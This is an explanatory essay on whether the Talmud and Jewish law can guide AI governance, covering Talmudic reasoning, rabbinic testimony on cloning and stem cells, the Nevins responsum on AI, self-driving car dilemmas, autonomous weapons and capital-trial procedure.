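# The Talmud and Jewish Law as Sources of Guidance for AI Governance

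## What are the Talmud and Jewish law, and why do people in AI policy turn to them?

The Talmud is the central legal work of rabbinic Judaism, a huge record of arguments that Jewish scholars in Palestine and Babylonia compiled over several centuries and finished in roughly the sixth or seventh century CE. Jewish law, or halakha, begins with the Torah (the Five Books of Moses). The Talmud develops it, and rabbis still add to it with their rulings today. It covers prayer, food and the Sabbath, as well as contracts, injuries, court procedure and medicine. Some people who work on AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that direct how people build and use AI) now recommend this material to their colleagues, while others think it has nothing to offer them.

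The disagreement became a public dispute in July 2026. Dean W. Ball, an American writer on AI policy, posted that every AI policy professional eventually has to read the Talmud, and critics replied that halakha will not solve AI governance. (A related objection is that a religion concerned with human beings is unfit for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts in practically every field.)

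Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, names Ball as a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *That Untravell'd World*, a June post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that would work on legislative proposals and on governance inside the company. He also wrote that OpenAI would have no editorial control over his newsletter or his X account, so his advice about the Talmud doesn't commit his employer to anything.

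Part of the background to Ball's recommendation of the Talmud is that he sees few precedents for what he is working on. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he called the leading AI company "a new kind of institution under the sun". But his longer statements since July lean on other books. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) draws on James Madison and David Hume. He worries that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, that AI may free them of that need, and that written guarantees (Madison's "parchment barriers") will not protect people by themselves. At a Harvard lecture in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball predicted that governments and companies would build much of frontier AI governance "in a state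 of crisis", and complained that nobody had a positive vision of future institutions. Someone with those worries might take an interest in a legal system that ran for most of its history without a state behind it. That connection is only an illustration, since neither Ball's August essay nor the Crimson's account of the lecture makes it.

### The Mishnah and the Gemara

The Talmud has two layers. The older one is the Mishnah, a collection of legal rulings and disputes in terse Hebrew. Tradition credits Rabbi Judah the Prince with editing it around 200 CE. It has 63 tractates, on subjects from farming and festivals to damages and divorce. Many of its paragraphs set one named rabbi's ruling beside another's, often without giving reasons.

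Later generations of rabbis supplied and debated the reasons for the Mishnah's rulings. Their discussion, mostly in Aramaic, is called the Gemara, and the Mishnah and Gemara together make up the Talmud. Scholars in Palestine produced one Talmud and scholars in Babylonia a longer one, which became the more authoritative. "The Talmud" without further description means the Babylonian one. It fills about 2,700 double-sided leaves in the standard edition and mixes legal argument with folklore, biblical interpretation and medical advice, unlike a statute book. Some disputes end with the word *teiku*, "let it stand", which marks a question the rabbis left open.

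The best way to see how a discussion moves is to follow one. Tractate Bava Metzia opens with two people who come before a court gripping the same garment. Each says that he found it and that all of it is his. The Mishnah's ruling is that each must swear that he owns no less than half, and then they divide it. If one claims the whole and the other claims only half, the first swears to no less than three quarters and the second to no less than a quarter, and they divide it in those shares. (Both agree that half belongs to the first claimant, so they split only the half that is in dispute.)

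The rabbis of the Gemara begin by asking why each claimant says both "I found it" and "it is all mine", when one of the two would do. They conclude that the Mishnah covers two cases, a garment that was found and a garment that was bought. A man might justify grabbing a share of a found garment on the grounds that the other finder paid nothing for it. With a bought garment he needs a different excuse, perhaps that the other man can take his money and buy another. If the Mishnah had covered only one of these cases, a reader could have supposed that the oath did not apply in the other.

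The Talmud then raises a more serious objection. In a different dispute, an earlier sage called Ben Nannas had protested against letting both sides swear when one of them had to be swearing falsely, and the garment ruling seems to allow the same thing. The Talmud answers that the two may have picked up the garment at the same moment, in which case both oaths are true. The objection fails, but the answer limits the ruling to cases in which both parties could be telling the truth. Further on, Rabbi Yohanan explains that the sages imposed the oath so that people would not seize other people's clothes and claim them as their own.

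So the reader starts with a bare ruling and, within a few pages, learns its purpose and scope and sees its relation to another ruling tested. People who praise the Talmud's method mostly have this kind of reasoning in mind.

### Codes, responsa and who decides

It is hard to find a practical ruling quickly in the Talmud, so from the Middle Ages on, scholars wrote codes. Maimonides finished the *Mishneh Torah* around 1180. It stated the law subject by subject and left out most of the arguments and the names of those who made them. His contemporary Abraham ben David of Posquières attacked him for these omissions, because a judge who disagreed with a ruling could no longer see what it was based on. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch*, first printed in 1565, became the standard code after Moses Isserles added notes on the customs of central and eastern European Jews.

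As codes age, questions come up that they don't settle. Someone then writes to a rabbi, who replies with a reasoned answer called a responsum. The rabbi works through the Talmud, the codes and earlier responsa, and explains which settled case the new one resembles. Rabbis have written responsa for more than a thousand years, and questions about electricity, organ transplants and self-driving cars have entered halakha mainly through them.

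No single authority decides Jewish law for all Jews, so a legislator who asked for the halakhic position on AI would get several. Judaism has had no supreme court since late antiquity. In Orthodox communities authority rests with the *posek*, or decisor, a scholar whose rulings people accept because they trust the scholar's learning and judgment. Two respected decisors can give opposite answers to the same question. Israel's state rabbinical courts have legal power over Jewish marriage and divorce. In the Conservative movement a committee votes on responsa, sometimes approving several that conflict, and congregational rabbis choose among them. Reform Judaism generally treats halakha as a source of guidance and leaves the decision to the individual.

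Some rabbis would add that a person cannot learn the method from books alone. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, December 2026) reports that Rabbi Aharon Harel, an Israeli yeshiva head, uses AI almost every day but warns against treating it as a halakhic authority. According to a summary of his view in NEWSru.co.il's *Может ли нейросеть заменить раввина?* (2026), a halakhic ruling depends on the personal and spiritual qualities of the person making it, as well as on logic and knowledge of the texts. This is one rabbi's opinion, and it concerns chatbots, not AI policy. But if he is right, a policy team that copies the form of Talmudic argument will still lack part of what makes it work.

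### What "guidance" could mean

People who argue about whether the Talmud can guide AI governance are often arguing about different jobs.

One use of these sources is in designing institutions. A lab needs some way to hear objections before it releases a model, and to record who disagreed and why. A country may want independent bodies to certify AI systems. For these purposes, policymakers can borrow a procedure or a form of organisation without relying on the content of the rabbis' rulings. Kalman (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast on religion and AI policy, discussed kosher supervision as a modern model for AI certification. Private agencies inspect food factories and license a symbol for the label, and an agency loses its business if shoppers stop trusting its symbol.

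A legislature writing law about AI has to settle questions such as who pays when an automated system injures someone, or which decisions a machine may not make alone. The substance of old rulings is relevant here because lawmakers might want to adopt a rule, or at least the distinction behind it.

Another task is choosing values for the model itself. This is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or what is right. Some developers write a model constitution, a statement of values and rules, and train the model on it. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic described in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and those choices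 guide a further round of training. Whoever writes the principles influences the answers that very large numbers of people receive, and most of those people had no say in the principles. AI companies have consulted clergy about such questions. Borrowing from any religion to choose a model's values requires much more trust than borrowing from it to design a committee.

The distinction between method and content applies to all of these. Method is how the texts argue and decide, and content is what they permit, forbid and value. In the garment passage, testing a ruling against Ben Nannas's protest and finding how the cases differ is method, while the rule that claimants split what they both hold is content. The oath is harder to classify because it looks like a procedure that could be used elsewhere, but it deters only those who fear swearing falsely, and in the world of the Mishnah that meant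 fearing God.

Writers who compare Judaism and AI don't always say whether they are using Judaism to guide AI or AI to explain Judaism. Diamond, a retired technology executive, uses AI to explain Judaism in *From Program to Agent*. He describes Judaism as a governance system for human agents who drift from their purposes, with the Talmud as its "case-analysis engine". His essay gives little direct support to anyone who wants to use Judaism to govern AI.

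### David Hoze's case

David Hoze's *The Operating System AI Governance Is Missing* makes the fullest direct argument for turning to Jewish law for guidance on AI. It argues that AI governance keeps failing because the liberal societies that built AI have no agreed account of what AI should be for, and that Jewish law has both such an account and working procedures for applying it. Hoze insists that the relevance of halakha (Jewish law) is "not a metaphor".

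Hoze begins with a theorem. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that some reasonable definitions of a fair prediction cannot all hold at once. To see why, suppose a tool flags people as likely to commit another crime. In each of two groups, it flags 75% of those who will reoffend, and 75% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
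|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 125 | 50 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 25% (125 of 500) | about 6% (50 of 800) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, its designers cannot close that gap without creating another. Hoze's real-world example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The tool's developer pointed out that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

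When different kinds of fairness conflict, someone has to choose between them, and Hoze objects that regulators leave that choice to companies. He says halakha ranks conflicting obligations. Saving a life overrides almost everything else, biblical duties outweigh rabbinic ones, and breaking a rule by acting is worse than breaking it by failing to act. For criminal sentencing, he would rank first the fairness measure that produces the fewest false accusations against the most vulnerable, because the tradition considers convicting the innocent worse than acquitting the guilty. He cites a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal.

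From there Hoze works through other problems in the same way, pairing a modern failure with a Jewish legal idea:

- **Who is liable when an AI system does harm.** Hoze uses the Talmud's distinctions between direct and indirect damage, and a ruling that a person who hands a lit torch to someone without mental capacity remains responsible for the fire. The AI, in his analogy, is the one holding the torch.
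- **Machines and killing.** He takes up the law of the pursuer, which permits force against an attacker but not the sacrifice of an innocent third party, and applies it to military targeting and self-driving cars.
- **Consent.** Job applicants often don't know that software has rejected them. Hoze reads the biblical ban on placing a stumbling block before the blind as covering anyone whom a gap in knowledge leaves unable to protect themselves. To this he adds the duty not to stand idly by a neighbour's blood, which he thinks obliges developers to build systems that act on dangers they detect.
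- **Whose values a model should have.** Halakha, in his account, keeps its foundations fixed and its applications flexible, and he sees Constitutional AI as a young attempt at the same design. He also admires the Talmud's habit of preserving views that lost, in case a later court needs them.

The last problem Hoze raises is that several leading researchers in algorithmic fairness have moved to other work, including Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject and has described his disillusionment with it. Hoze takes this as a sign that the field needs a different foundation rather than better algorithms.

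He writes that the field "does not need to adopt Jewish theology" but should examine "Jewish methodology". However, his list of methodology includes some moral content. Reasoning from cases and preserving minority opinions are methods, but the duty to prevent harm is a moral rule. The priority order combines method and content, because it uses a ranking and also puts human life at the top.

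## How have Jewish legal texts been applied to medicine, self-driving cars and weapons?

Rabbis were answering questions about new technology long before they were asked about AI, and in medicine the US government formally sought their views. In February 1997, news broke that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of doctors, scientists, lawyers and ethicists, ninety days to advise him on cloning people. The commission heard Protestant and Catholic speakers on 13 March, and two rabbis and a Muslim scholar the next morning.

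### Two rabbis on cloning

The rabbis were Elliot Dorff of the University of Judaism in Los Angeles, who belongs to the Conservative movement, and Moshe Tendler of Yeshiva University, an Orthodox Talmudist who also taught biology. In the hearing transcript from the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997), both argue from duties and neither wants an outright ban.

Dorff first ran quickly through moral worries, such as who would be cloned and for what purposes. His theological argument started from Genesis, where God puts Adam in the garden to work it and to preserve it, and he treated these as two obligations that people have to balance. He then argued that healing is a duty as well as a permission. His source was a verse in Deuteronomy about lost property: if you must return your neighbour's lost ox, you must surely return his lost health. (The rabbis of the Talmud, in Sanhedrin 73a,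 noticed that the Hebrew for "return it to him" also allows the reading "return him to himself".)

Dorff also used a famous image from Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:5, where judges warn witnesses in a capital case how much is at stake. A man stamps many coins from one die and they all come out alike, but God stamps every person from the die of Adam and no two are the same. Dorff argued that even a clone would be unique, because it would share only genes with the original and would have its own history and personality. Cloning might therefore remind people that a person is more than a body. He was stretching the image a long way, since its purpose in the Mishnah is to frighten witnesses out of perjury.

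Tendler's main text was God's command to "fill the earth and master it". He drew the limits of that mastery from the story of Anah, a minor figure in Genesis who, according to the Talmud, first crossed a horse with a donkey. Tendler said that people are guests in God's house, and a guest may eat the cake but shouldn't rearrange the furniture. He worried that cloning would confuse the generations, since a clone might count as a child or a younger brother, and Jewish rules on inheritance and honouring parents depend on which. Yet he said he would clone a sterile man whose whole family had died in the Holocaust, because he considered infertility an illness.

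Dorff and Tendler differed over who should apply the restrictions. Dorff wanted the law to forbid the worst abuses, such as making a clone for its organs and then destroying it, and would have left most other supervision to ethics committees and research review boards with members from outside medicine. Tendler wanted strict limits on motive, so that anyone who wished to clone a person would have to explain why. They also disagreed about the law itself, which Tendler said expresses the will of the American people and "has nothing to do with ethics and morals". Dorff thought the law could reflect moral disagreement among citizens. He said the government should stay out of questions like abortion, and that he should teach his own community what Judaism requires.

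David Cox, a geneticist on the commission, asked what to do when a well-meant treatment helps a few people and hurts many others. Tendler answered that rabbis have a category for acts that are permissible but that a rabbi won't announce as permitted, because he fears what the public will do with the permission. A rabbi can handle such cases by advising people one at a time, but a legislature has to publish its rules, and Tendler told the commissioners that this was why they were sitting there.

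Other rabbis were more hostile to cloning. Tendler told the commission that Israel's Chief Rabbi Lau had just prohibited all cloning research, and joked that Lau would change his mind once he read what cloning meant. JTA reported that Britain's chief rabbi, Jonathan Sacks, called later plans to clone people "a new low in playing roulette with human life".

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission quoted both rabbis at length in *Religious Perspectives*, the chapter on religion in its report *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), as examples of the belief that people are God's partners in improving creation. The commission wanted to know how far religious arguments rest on premises that outsiders can share, and it found no single religious view. It recommended continuing the moratorium on federal funding and passing a law against creating a child by cloning, which Congress would have to review after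 three to five years. The members could agree on this because the technique was too dangerous for the fetus. Dorff had asked for regulation instead of a ban. Tendler had also raised the danger of abnormal births, and the commission did ask Congress to leave other research alone, as he wanted, but both positions can be reached without the Talmud.

### Stem cells and the forty days

In May 1999 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission held a workshop at Georgetown University on embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. Scientists obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old. Dorff and Tendler testified again, joined by Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at San Francisco State University. Their testimony is in the commission's *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (2000). Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish Medical Ethics* notes that the speakers did not officially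 represent their denominations.

All three relied on a line that the Talmud draws at forty days of pregnancy. Dorff cited Yevamot 69b, which discusses the right of a priest's daughter to eat *terumah*, produce set aside for priestly families. She loses the right if she marries a man who is not a priest, and regains it if he dies and leaves her without children. If she is newly pregnant when he dies, Rav Hisda says she may eat *terumah* for the first forty days of the pregnancy, because until then whatever she carries is "mere water". Rav Hisda was deciding who could eat priestly food, so applying his ruling to what a scientist may do with an embryo in a dish requires a further argument.

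Dorff gave no legal status to an embryo outside the womb, because it isn't part of anyone's body and, with the technology of the time, had no chance of becoming a person where it was. He still opposed most abortions in the first forty days, because an embryo in the womb does have that chance. Tendler required both implantation and forty days of development before treating an embryo as a human being. On either view, scientists could use spare embryos from fertility clinics.

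The two rabbis disagreed sharply about abortion after the fortieth day. Dorff held that the fetus is like "the thigh of its mother" for most of the pregnancy. Abortion is therefore usually forbidden, because people may not injure their own bodies, but it becomes a duty when the pregnancy endangers the woman's life or her physical or mental health. Tendler called abortion after forty days homicide and allowed it only to save the mother's life. They also disagreed about tissue from abortions that Jewish law forbids. Dorff's permission to use fetal tissue assumed that the abortion had been legitimate. Tendler argued that the product of a forbidden act can be used, and gave the example of the mule, which Jewish law forbids people to breed but allows its owner to work.

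Even the forty days need interpreting. Dorff noted that Immanuel Jakobovits, a former British chief rabbi, had suggested that the Talmudic count began at the first missed period, which would put the line nearly two months after conception. Tendler gave the destruction of an eight-week-old fetus as an example of homicide, and eight weeks is only just past that line.

Zoloth was the most cautious of the three about method. She said that no Talmudic discussion directly addresses the new technology, and that the rabbis' world bears "scant analogy" to it. She had herself compared the embryos used in research to a *terefah*, the Talmud's term for a person with a fatal organic defect. Killing such a person is a grave sin, but a court does not execute the killer. The comparison relied on her understanding that researchers used only embryos that could never develop. While she was writing, fertility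 medicine improved and some of these embryos became usable. She left open whether an embryo counts as doomed merely because its parents no longer want it.

Later in 1999 the commission recommended federal funding for research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The rabbis had supported this position, but so had a speaker from the United Church of Christ and a Catholic theologian, Margaret Farley, so it is hard to show that the Talmud changed the result. The episode does show that a secular body can weigh arguments from Jewish law alongside others without giving them special authority.

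### The Nevins responsum on AI

Twenty years later, Rabbi Daniel Nevins appealed to this history to justify writing about AI. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), he argued that Judaism should contribute to the public debate on machine ethics as it had to bioethics, and complained of "negligible engagement by halakhic authorities" so far. Nevins was then dean of the rabbinical school at the Jewish Theological Seminary, the Conservative movement's main seminary. He wrote the responsum for the movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, which approved it on 19 June 2019 by 18 votes to none, with no abstentions and with Dorff voting in favor.

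Nevins asked three questions:

1. Are Jews liable under Jewish law for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath?
2. Should developers build ethical principles from halakha into systems for transport, medicine and war, and let those systems make life-or-death decisions?
3. Could a robot perform a *mitzvah* (a religious duty), and could anyone treat it as a person, or even as a Jew?

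He starts with the Talmud's law of agency, which lets one person act for another. The rabbis say in Kiddushin 41b that "a person's agent is like him." They derive this from the Passover lamb, which the Torah tells the whole community to slaughter even though only one person does it. Rabbi Yannai limits the rule, saying that an agent who separates a Jewish farmer's tithes must also be Jewish, because a non-Jew has no duty to tithe.

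A passage in Eruvin 31b offers a closer parallel to machines. On the Sabbath a Jew may walk only a limited distance from home, but can extend the limit in one direction by having food placed there beforehand. If he sends the food with an elephant or a monkey, the arrangement is invalid unless he has told another person to receive it. Rav Hisda says the sender stands and watches to make sure the animal delivers it. Later rabbis used the idea of a "monkey's act" to let a postal service carry a bill of divorce between two qualified people. Nevins infers that a non-human agent might carry out a middle step of a ritual act if someone bound by the duty both begins and completes the act. A robot could then help with a *mitzvah* without being the one who performs it.

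On the first question the important rule is that there is no agency for wrongdoing. If A sends B to steal an ox, B is the thief and can't plead orders, because, in the Talmud's words, "If the master speaks, and a student speaks, to whom do we listen?" The master is God. This reasoning needs an agent who owes God obedience in the first place. In Bava Metzia 10b, Ravina limits the rule to agents whom the prohibition binds, and Rav Sama limits it to agents who are free to refuse. As an illustration, take an AI agent that commits a fraud while carrying out an instruction. No commandment binds the software, so on Ravina's test the person who sent it remains liable. Rav Sama's test is harder to apply to a system that chooses its own way of doing a task. (What that person owes the victim is a matter for the law of damages.)

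In Sanhedrin 65b, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. Grossman's *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* (2024) collects later scholars' views of this creature. Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century mystic, thought that such a creature could have no more than animal life. Gershon Leiner, in the nineteenth century, held that Rava's man lacked full humanity, but that a perfectly righteous person could make a complete one. Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether a man made in this way might count as a Jew. Most of these writers treated silence as the sign of what was missing, which is of little help in judging chatbots, which can reply. Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell (2020), in *From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague*, argue that the danger of treating robots as moral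 persons is its effect on people's own moral development, whatever the robots may lack.

Nevins concludes that a human must remain responsible for life-and-death decisions. In The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*, he explains that a person "needs to be in the mix" whenever someone could die, because people feel the weight of such a decision and others can hold them accountable for mistakes.

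The responsum also contains a serious argument against this, which Nevins credits to Yoni Brafman, a colleague at the seminary. If machines come to act with more moral consistency than people do, using them might be obligatory as well as permitted. Nevins notes that 37,461 people died on American roads in 2016 and that driver error causes about 90% of such deaths. Jewish law puts saving life above almost everything else, so it would be hard to justify requiring a human driver once the machine is clearly safer. The Algemeiner's *Judaism Teaches Us That AI Must Never Overtake Human Decision-Making* (2025), an opinion piece prompted by Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles, grants that computers don't drink or text at the wheel but still objects to leaving such choices to them.

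Nobody can approve a swerve in the half second before a crash, so responsibility for a self-driving car has to mean responsibility for its design, its testing and the decision to put it on the road.

The unanimous vote gives the responsum standing only in the Conservative movement. Orthodox Jews do not regard the committee as an authority. Grossman, writing in an Orthodox journal, calls the responsum "thoughtful, detailed, and comprehensive", labels its author "Conservative" and treats it as a good article rather than an authoritative ruling.

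### A car with two bad choices

In a conversation published by Sefaria, the online library of Jewish texts, a rabbi describes a self-driving car carrying one passenger towards a hundred people who have suddenly appeared in the road. The car can save them only by steering into a brick wall, which will probably kill the passenger. In a second version, a single bystander, rather than a wall, is in the car's only other path. Shelley Hebert, a Times of Israel blogger, describes a class in which Rabbi Yona Reiss taught the dilemma as a conflict between the ban on murder and the duty to rescue.

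In Sanhedrin 74a, a man tells a sage that the governor of his town has ordered him to kill someone or die himself. The sage answers that he must let himself be killed: "Who says that your blood is redder? Perhaps that man's blood is redder." Nobody may decide that his own life is worth more than another innocent person's. Applied to self-driving cars, this principle counts against a manufacturer's promise that its cars will always put the buyer first, at least where that means steering into somebody else. It doesn't settle whether a hundred lives outweigh one.

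The eighth chapter of Terumot in the Jerusalem Talmud considers whether a group may give up one person to save the rest. Bandits stop some travellers and threaten to kill them all unless they hand over one of their number to be killed. The travellers must all die rather than hand anyone over. But if the bandits name someone, as King David's general did when he demanded the rebel Sheba son of Bichri from a besieged town, the group may give him up. Resh Lakish allows this only if the named person already deserves death, as Sheba did, while Rabbi Yohanan allows it even if he doesn't.

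The text then tells of a man called Ulla, who is wanted by the authorities and flees to Rabbi Joshua ben Levi in Lod. The authorities surround the town and threaten to destroy it, and Rabbi Joshua persuades Ulla to give himself up. The prophet Elijah, who used to visit the rabbi, stops coming. When he returns, he asks whether he should appear to informers. Rabbi Joshua protests that he followed the law as taught, and Elijah asks whether that is a law for the pious. So the rabbi may have acted legally but still done something a better man would have avoided. Maimonides later sided with Resh Lakish, and added that even when the law permits handing someone over, nobody should advise people to do it.

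The question of whose blood is redder can't explain why the travellers must all die rather than hand one over, since that person would have died with the rest anyway. Joseph Karo, who wrote the *Shulchan Aruch*, discussed this objection and suggested that the sages had a received tradition that went beyond the reason they gave. Unlike the traveller, the lone bystander will live if the car keeps going straight. If the law forbids giving up even someone who is doomed, it seems to forbid killing the bystander all the more.

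Abraham Isaiah Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century authority known as the Chazon Ish, imagined an arrow flying towards many people and someone who can deflect it so that it kills one person on the other side. He wrote that handing a man to killers is a cruel act in itself, and the rescue of the others only follows from it. Deflecting an arrow is in itself an act of rescue, and it is an accident that someone is standing on the other side. Perhaps, then, one should try to lose as few lives as possible. He did not rule on the question and wrote that it needed further study. Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem judge who wrote many responsa on medicine, later took the opposite view, holding that a driver should not actively turn the car towards one person to save many.

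| Text or authority | The case | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sanhedrin 74a | Kill an innocent person or die | Die |
| Terumot 8 | Hand over any one of the group or all die | All die |
| Terumot 8, Resh Lakish | The killers name one person | Hand him over only if he already deserves death |
| Terumot 8, Rabbi Yohanan | The killers name one person | The group may hand him over |
| Chazon Ish | Deflect an arrow from many towards one | Perhaps permitted, left open |
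| Waldenberg | Steer a car away from many towards one | Forbidden |

The traveller and the archer's bystander are particular people in front of whoever must choose, but an engineer writes a self-driving car's rule months before a crash, when anyone in town might turn out to be in the crowd or standing alone. A rule that always steers towards fewer people lowers everyone's chance of being killed, including that of the person who eventually dies because of it. That looks more like Karelitz's rescue than the bandits' demand. But one could object that the car still turns towards a person who would have lived, and that choosing this in advance makes it more deliberate. The old texts don't resolve this disagreement.

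Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli scholar of the Talmud with a doctorate in physics, has lectured on the subject. His *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life* assumes that autonomous cars save lives overall, then takes up the bandits' demand and the difference between acting and standing by. According to a summary of his views on his website, he also thinks the usual puzzle is out of date, because today's cars learn to drive much as people do and don't carry an instruction for every situation. He is right that there may be no line of code telling the car to swerve, but the developers still choose what the car learns from and which behaviour they reward. They can also stage crashes in simulation to see what the car does, and a regulator could ask for those results.

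The tradition settled some of these questions centuries ago, but not all of them, contrary to Hoze's claim. A person may not murder an innocent to save himself, and a group may not pick a victim to satisfy killers. The question closest to the self-driving car's situation is whether one may redirect a danger from many people to one. That was still open when Karelitz wrote about it in the twentieth century, and later authorities did not agree.

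### Autonomous weapons

Rabbinic writing on weapons is even scarcer. Grossman left the subject out of his 2024 survey because he found so little, and referred readers to a few pages of the Nevins responsum and a paper by the Israeli scholar Nadav Berman.

Nevins describes three levels of human control over the use of force. With a human "in the loop", a person must authorise each use of force. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can cancel an attack. With humans "out of the loop", people learn of an attack only afterwards. He wrote that more than 90 countries had autonomous military systems in 2019, mostly for surveillance. Some could already use force, including the Israeli systems Harpy, which circles for hours looking for enemy radar to attack, and Trophy, which defends tanks and can return fire automatically. Commanders are tempted to reduce human control because computers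 process some kinds of data much faster than people do.

In a passage that Nevins quotes, Berman objects that people learn good and evil by sensing the world and one another physically, and that it is "the body that makes us vulnerable and at the same time punishable". He thinks writers on robot ethics neglect this because they picture morality as a kind of calculation. A weapon that can't be hurt doesn't know what it is doing to its target, and no court can punish it.

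Nevins reports an opposing view from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, who argues that soldiers have a poor moral record in war and that autonomous weapons could refuse attacks that break international law. Berman and Arkin are partly answering different questions, since Arkin wants fewer unlawful deaths and Berman asks who can understand and answer for a killing. An army could try to satisfy both by using the machine as a check on its soldiers and keeping a commander who can be punished behind every attack. That gets harder as attacks become faster and more numerous, because a commander who approves hundreds of targets an hour has little time to judge each one and is responsible mostly in a formal sense.

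Nevins illustrates what a person can add with an incident from September 1983, when Soviet sensors falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty sensed that something was wrong and looked for confirmation before raising the alarm. Nevins asks whether an automated system would have waited. Abraham is less worried by the technology. He uses autonomous cars and autonomous weapons as his two clear examples of the fear of AI, and he thinks primitive religious fears affect even committed atheists in such debates.

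The law of the pursuer, which Hoze applies to military targeting, lets a bystander kill someone who is chasing another person to murder him. In Sanhedrin 74a, Rabbi Jonathan ben Saul adds that a rescuer who kills the pursuer when wounding a limb would have stopped him is himself liable to death. If an army adopted that standard, its weapons would have to recognise an attacker and judge whether something short of killing would be enough. Nevins doubted in 2019 that an armed robot could reliably tell a child with an ice cream from a soldier pointing a pistol. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but meeting Rabbi Jonathan's condition would take more than recognising a pistol. It is also unclear how far his rule applies to war, because it concerns a rescuer and a single attacker, and some halakhic authorities hold that war between nations has separate rules.

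## Does structured argument lead to better decisions?

Most people who recommend the Talmud to policymakers do so for its method. They assume that groups make fewer mistakes when they argue in an orderly way. The rabbis relied on that assumption most heavily in their rules for capital trials, where a mistake could kill someone.

### Claim, objection, answer

A court that tried capital cases had 23 judges and needed a majority of two to convict. In Sanhedrin 17a the rabbis point out that 23 votes can never produce a majority of exactly two, since a 12 to 11 vote gives a majority of one and a 13 to 10 vote gives a majority of three. Rabbi Abbahu answers that it can happen if one judge says "I do not know". The court then stops counting him and adds two judges, and the 24 who vote can split 13 to 11.

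Rabbi Abbahu also states outright that a court which adds judges in this way has an even number of members. The Talmud explains that he says this, though it seems obvious, because a reader might otherwise think the undecided judge still belonged to the court and that his colleagues would have to listen if he thought of an argument later.

Rabbi Abbahu's first answer meets the objection by limiting the cases the rule covers, as the answer about the disputed garment did. The question "Isn't that obvious?" is also useful, because answering it requires showing what each statement adds.

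Students still learn the Talmud in pairs, a practice called *havruta*, from an Aramaic word for companionship. One partner reads a passage aloud and explains it, and the other looks for flaws in the explanation. In Bava Metzia 84a, Rabbi Yohanan has lost his study partner, Resh Lakish, and his colleagues send him a learned replacement who backs up everything he says with a supporting source. Rabbi Yohanan is miserable and complains that he already knows he is right. He says that Resh Lakish used to raise 24 objections to each statement, and that the 24 answers made the law clearer.

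But the rabbis didn't think that the best debater should always win. Sanhedrin 17a requires a judge to be able to argue that a dead creeping animal is ritually pure, although the Torah says plainly that it is not. Rabbi Meir had that talent. Oren's *Argumentation and Its Limits* discusses a passage in Eruvin 13b which says that he was the finest scholar of his generation, but that the law did not follow him because he argued so well for either side that his colleagues couldn't get to the bottom of his opinion. Oren also describes recent scholarship on the Talmud's last editors, who valued argument for its own sake and happily left disputes unresolved. A court can't do that, because it has to acquit the defendant or put him to death.

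### How the court tried a capital case

Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:1 sets out the procedure by contrast with lawsuits over money, which need only three judges. Several of its rules favour the defendant:

- The discussion opens with arguments for acquittal.
- A majority of one acquits, but conviction takes a majority of two.
- Anyone present may argue for acquittal, including the students who sit in front of the judges. Only judges may argue for conviction.
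- A judge who has argued for conviction may switch sides, but one who has argued for acquittal may not. (In Sanhedrin 34a, Rav limits this ban to the deliberations and lets a judge change his mind at the verdict.)
- The court may acquit on the same day, but it has to wait until the next day to convict.
- New arguments can reopen a conviction but not an acquittal.

If the first day ends without an acquittal, Mishnah Sanhedrin 5:5 requires the judges to go off in pairs, eat little, drink no wine and discuss the case all night. In the morning each judge restates his position, and the scribes correct anyone who misremembers it. If the vote is 12 to 11 for conviction, the court adds judges two at a time, up to 71. If the vote is then 36 to 35 for conviction, the two sides debate until someone who favoured conviction changes his mind.

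The order of speaking also differs. In lawsuits over money the most senior judge speaks first, but in capital cases Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:2 has the judges begin "from the side", where the least senior sit. The rabbis' stated reason is deference. In Sanhedrin 36a, Rabbi Aha bar Papa reads a verse about speaking in a dispute as a ban on contradicting the chief judge, so if the chief judge spoke first for conviction, nobody could answer him. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Yose ben Hanina draws the opposite rule from the same verse, that nobody should speak before the greatest judge. On Rabbi Aha's reading, the court gets independent opinions even though its members remain deferential.

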